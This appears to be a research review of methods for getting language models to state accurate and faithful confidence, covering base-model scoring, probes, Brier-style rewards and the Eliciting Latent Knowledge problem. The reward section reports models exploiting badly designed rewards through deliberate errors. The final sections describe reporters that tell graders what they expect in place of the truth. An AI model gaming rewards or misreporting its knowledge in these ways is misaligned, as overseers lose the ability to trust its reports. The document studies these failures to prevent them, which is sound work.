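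Base models trained only on old text would allow a cleaner test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured the probability such models gave to short descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The probabilities began to fall for events shortly before the models' cutoff dates and stayed lower for later events. This shows that the later facts were unfamiliar, but a model can give the true outcome a low probability either because it spread its probability sensibly over many outcomes or because it put most of it on a wrong one. To distinguish these two cases, researchers would have to give the model a set of possible outcomes and compare its probabilities with what happened.

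The wording of those outcomes would matter. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, found that models trained mostly on modern text could score below chance on long answers from earlier periods, because they gave modern phrasing a higher probability than the authentic text. A model trained on text from before 1914 could instead favor the phrasing of its own time, so the outcomes would need to be short and written in the language of that period.

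## How can honest uncertainty be elicited?

Most people see only what a post-trained model writes, and its stated confidence often leaves out information that its hidden states or its base model contain. Researchers have tried to recover this information by using the base model, training on graded answers and changing the prompt. Some of these methods are meant to make stated confidence match how often the model is right, and others to make it match how strongly the model favours its answer.

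### Accurate and faithful confidence

Suppose a post-trained model answers 100 questions about famous people, and 19 of 20 sampled replies agree on each one. It gets 79 right and misses the rest because of misleading associations, such as the one between Obama and Chicago. A stated confidence of 79% would be accurate, which is what someone needs when deciding whether to rely on an answer. A stated confidence of 95% would be faithful, meaning that it matches the model's internal confidence, measured here by the agreement among its replies. Researchers need the faithful figure to check whether the model reports its own state honestly.

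Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measure faithfulness by splitting a reply into N assertions and comparing how decisive each one sounds with how consistently the model makes it:

F = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ |dec(Aₙ) − conf(Aₙ)|.

A separate language model rates the decisiveness of each assertion from 0 to 1 and judges how many of 20 further replies support it. For example, in the reply "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", the wording might score 1 for the first assertion and 0.5 for the second. If all the other replies support both assertions, F is 1 − (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The score for a whole dataset is an average of F in which every level of internal confidence counts equally.

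*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence, which is right for a model that always sounds certain. But a model that gives every answer a decisiveness of 0.5 is on average only 0.25 away from its internal confidence, so it scores 0.75 even though users can't infer its confidence from its wording.

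Liu and colleagues tested 14 post-trained models and two base models on ten datasets. When the models weren't asked to express uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, because they nearly always sounded certain. For nine of the 16 models, the correlation between faithfulness and calibration error across datasets was weaker than 0.25, so good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on the other.

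The researchers also report that two methods for making confidence more accurate lowered faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. This is weaker evidence of a conflict between accurate confidence and faithfulness than it seems, because even the worst possible wording would score 0.25 if a model's answers covered every level of confidence. Scores near 0.10 therefore suggest that the confidence values covered only part of the range, which would distort the average regardless of wording.

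### Reading the base model

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a base model is to sample several answers and group them by meaning, as in the tests of semantic calibration. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) tried this with ten samples on three base models and their chat versions. They found that sampling could give good calibration but separated right answers from wrong ones very poorly. Ten samples can require 45 comparisons between pairs of answers, and the resulting estimate is still rough. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time, that answer's share among ten samples has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

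Sampling also can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two post-trained models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, 100 trivia questions, one of which they later excluded as disputed, and sampled three more answers to each. All three extra answers repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight.

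Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, avoid sampling. A post-trained model writes the answer, and a program then feeds the question and answer to the base model and averages the probabilities that the base model gives to the answer's T tokens:

confidence = (1/T) Σₜ P_base(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Running a second model takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a linear map that estimates the base model's final hidden states from the post-trained model's. The base model's output layer then turns these estimates into probabilities. Training the map requires no graded answers, because the estimates only have to be close to the base model's actual hidden states.

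Across five datasets and three model families, scoring answers with the full base model cut calibration error by an average of 42.9% relative to the best existing methods that use no graded answers, and the linear map cut it by 35.3%. The table shows the calibration error for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four sets of questions.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD |
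|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own token probabilities | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.383 | 0.526 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.177 | 0.269 | 0.357 | 0.360 |
| Linear map to the base model | 0.039 | 0.249 | 0.209 | 0.313 |
| Full base model | 0.031 | 0.246 | 0.187 | 0.296 |
| Own probabilities, temperature set with graded answers | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.091 |

The base model brought the error close to zero only on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, it did little better than the stated confidence, and a single temperature chosen using graded answers did far better than either. Part of the remaining error may come from averaging the token probabilities, so the base model could be better calibrated than it appears here. Suppose a wrong name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.95 and 0.98. The base model gives the whole name a probability of about 19%, but the average is 71%, because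 the later tokens are easy to predict once the name has begun.

On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the base model seems to have added information as well as correcting the scale. Its calibration error for Llama's answers was 0.038, about the same as the 0.031 from adjusting the temperature, but its Brier score was much better (0.147 compared with 0.202), so it must have separated right answers from wrong ones better. The linear map's Brier score was almost as good, at 0.150, which means most of this information was still in the post-trained model's hidden states.

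Sampling a base model and BaseCal both rely on the base model's probabilities matching its training text. This match holds whether the model has learned facts or what people write, so both methods should fail on popular myths and on false answers that the text strongly suggests.

### Training on graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a model that imitated human writers perfectly would inherit their poor calibration on unfamiliar tasks, so expecting well-calibrated confidence without further training is optimistic. This argument applies more to confidence expressed in words than to answer probabilities, which cross-entropy training calibrates directly. Kapoor and colleagues instead propose collecting a model's answers to many questions, grading them, and training the model to predict the grades.

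One study trained a small adapter on about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Each prompt contained the question, the model's answer and "Is the answer correct?", and the adapter learned to raise the probability of the correct token, "yes" or "no". Adding a loss term that kept the model's predictions close to the original ones lowered calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat the prompting and sampling methods on open-ended questions, and more data helped less after about 5,000.

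The predictor also worked on subjects nearly absent from its training data, and it gave lower confidence to unanswerable questions. A probe that left the hidden states unchanged beat the simpler methods on multiple-choice questions, but open-ended questions required training the model itself. The need for this training complicates the idea that the model already represents its uncertainty, since the training may improve the model's ability to check answers.

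Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether the predictor had only learned which questions are hard. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so that only the questions could help predict the grades. The resulting predictor did about as well as the probe but much worse than the one trained on the real answers, which must therefore use the answers as well as the difficulty of the questions.

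Predicting a model's errors doesn't seem to depend on self-knowledge. Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama did. This is useful because a strong open model can estimate the confidence of a commercial model whose hidden states are unavailable.

Other methods use graded answers to read the model's hidden states without changing its parameters. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained a probe on a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters that reasons before it states a probability, and so is presumably post-trained. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% came true only 70% of the time, and the model's calibration error was 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. The AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.756 and 0.758, so on these questions the stated figures separated right forecasts from wrong ones just as well and mainly needed rescaling. That gives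 little support to the title's suggestion that the model had information it wasn't reporting. The better evidence for the probe comes from questions based on other news sources. For one source, the probe's calibration error was 0.064, compared with 0.178 for the stated confidence.

Miao and Ungar went further and made the model state the probe's estimate. Their system reads the estimate from the hidden states, then steers the model until its stated confidence matches. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. They steer the model in a separate run that asks only for its confidence, because steering it while it solved the problem made its answers worse. The improvement comes from the probe, which was trained on the model's record of right and wrong answers, so printing the probe's estimate next to the answer should give calibration at least as good.

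### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, build calibration into reinforcement learning itself. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

The first term rewards a right answer and the second is a Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states q = p, where it equals p². Because p² increases with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. The table gives an example in which the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right and its second-best has 30%.

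| What the model does | Reward for correctness only | Brier penalty only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, states 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Best answer, states 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Second-best answer, states 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| Answer sure to be wrong, states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model is rewarded only for correctness, its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. Under the Brier penalty alone, the best policy is to give an answer that is sure to be wrong and state zero confidence.

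Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that a model can gain from deliberate errors if the reward gives the Brier penalty more weight than correctness. If the penalty has twice the weight, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberate error stated with zero confidence earns zero. They also found that models learned to exploit badly designed rewards of this kind on some questions in ordinary datasets.

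The same paper connects these rewards to a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed to discourage guessing. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. Stating a confidence q, say 70%, is like agreeing to answer whenever the threshold t is below q and to abstain otherwise. Averaging the score over all thresholds with weight 2(1 − t) gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use.

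Researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that come with paragraphs of evidence, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. They compared the trained model with the untrained base model, a model trained only for correctness, and a separate classifier trained to predict the errors of the correctness-only model.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
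|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Trained for correctness, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Trained for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but much of the gain came from matching the model's average confidence to its overall accuracy. A model that answered 62.1% of questions correctly and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. Some of the remaining information in the trained model's confidence may be about the prompt rather than the model, since a missing paragraph is a visible reason for doubt. On the other datasets, calibration error rose to 0.21, and the model's confidence in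 competing answers often added up to more than 100%.

The new reward improved calibration much more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty did. Prompting the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

AUROC rose here, but not when Wang and colleagues gave the post-trained Qwen3-8B a similar reward. The difference may arise because post-training had already made reports of low confidence too rare for the reward to strengthen. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier reward but also uses the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning, which might give the training more varied reports.

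### Changing the prompt

A prompt can't add information about whether an answer is right, so prompting works only if the model already has that information and the wording brings it out. Liu and colleagues' method, MetaFaith, uses a strong language model to write instructions that describe the assistant as good at judging its own certainty and give examples of hedging. On a set of questions about obscure facts, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness was 0.57 with a simple request to express uncertainty and 0.75 with these instructions. Human judges preferred the resulting replies 83% of the time.

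When the researchers removed the descriptions of self-assessment and kept the encouragement to hedge, GPT-4o mini still reached 0.68 to 0.69, so nearly two-thirds of the gain came from that encouragement. A model that hedged every answer equally would also get the final score of 0.75, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the instructions made the model hedge on the right answers or simply hedge more.

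The results for base models are even harder to interpret. With the best simple prompts, the base versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.58 and 0.53, compared with 0.61 and 0.60 for the instruction-tuned versions. But Liu and colleagues gave the instructions without solved examples, and a base model may continue the text after an instruction to hedge instead of following it.

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, avoid the model's habit of stating the same few figures. GPT-4 had given a confidence of 0.9 to half of all questions in earlier tests. They instead show a model two questions with its answers and ask which one it is more confident it answered correctly. After each question has been through several comparisons, an algorithm like those that rank chess players turns the choices into scores. In one version, question i has a positive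 score sᵢ, and the probability that the model prefers it to question j is

sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

The algorithm finds the scores that best fit all the choices. For example, if the model chooses one question over another three times out of four, the first question's score should be about three times the second's.

They tested five post-trained models on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured each model's accuracy on the questions it was most confident about, averaged over all possible cut-offs. The comparisons improved this measure by 3.5% over asking directly for a confidence figure and by 1.7% over sampling 15 answers with confidence figures, but sampling worked slightly better than the comparisons for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

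These scores only rank questions, so turning them into probabilities would require graded answers. They may also reflect only how hard the questions are for models in general, since the researchers didn't check whether another model's choices would predict the same errors equally well.

Stated confidence can be informative even without such methods. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, the confidence that DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 stated with their answers had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, far above most earlier results, although the two models made only 17 errors together. The stated confidence also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers kept each answer fixed and asked for its confidence again with equivalent prompts, including one that asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, the confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. If a user accepted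 only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, changing the prompt alone would reverse 4% to 9% of the decisions.

If a model faithfully reports a fixed internal confidence, its report should stay the same when it is asked an equivalent question. Rounding or noise in the report could explain small changes, but changes of 0.2 or more, which occurred for 4% to 9% of the answers, are hard to explain this way. Averaging over several prompts would probably make the figures more stable, but it would not correct an error that all the prompts share.

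### When the model has more information than its graders

Training on graded answers assumes that the grades are right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates what could go wrong when they aren't, using an imagined AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture, the predicted video looks fine, but the system must represent the tampering in some way to predict that video. The researchers would like to ask the system whether the diamond is still there.

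To make this possible, they add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions, and train it on scenes simple enough for people to label correctly. The reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which translates what the predictor represents into an answer, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the two reporters' answers to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in two cases.

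| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

If people notice all the tampering in the training scenes, the two reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss on the training data. If the people labelling the scenes make predictable mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces those mistakes.

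The same problem applies to stated confidence. A calibration reward teaches a model to state the probability that its grader will accept an answer. Suppose researchers had trained a model in 1980 to answer medical questions, and information scattered through laboratory reports made it 90% likely that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. Graders relying on textbooks of the time might accept "stress and acid" 95% of the time and "a bacterium" 5% of the time. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, "stress and acid" with 95% confidence would earn an average of 0.90, and "a bacterium" with 90% confidence would earn an average of −0.72. The training would teach the model to give a false answer with high confidence, and its graders would find it perfectly calibrated.

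This problem doesn't arise where graders can tell which answers are right, because the probability that an answer is true is then the same as the probability that they accept it. Otherwise, it grows as models improve, because grading errors make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes. An automatic check marked 14 of DeepSeek Flash's 100 trivia answers as wrong, but Meyer and colleagues found that four of these were right and another concerned a disputed question. In one case in the study, the official answer gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam singles titles, but the model had correctly answered eight. Scattered errors like these would only teach a model to state slightly lower confidence. Errors that follow a pattern are more harmful, because a model can learn to predict them.

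Some answers can be graded without relying on what people believe. A computer can check a formal proof, and an election forecast can be compared with the result. Training on such questions might teach a model to report its own information, even on questions that nobody can check. Christiano and colleagues consider this generalisation from easy questions to hard ones plausible, but they can't rule out that the model learns to simulate a person instead. A language model may learn to do that especially easily, since pre-training already rewards predicting what people write.

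Researchers have found counterexamples to training objectives meant to favour the direct translator. One proposal rewards a reporter whose answers vary between situations that look the same to a person, as the direct translator's do. But a human simulator could earn this reward by choosing at random among the explanations a person would find possible. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in a contest and gave prizes to 32, and it describes a possible failure for each of the main families of proposals. The centre was looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so these counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it usually would.

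Researchers could measure how often the failure occurs in practice by training a model on grades that are wrong in predictable ways. They could choose questions whose answers they know and withhold a relevant fact from the graders to cause these mistakes. After training, they could test whether the model's stated confidence on new questions of the same kind matches the correct answers or the graders' judgments.
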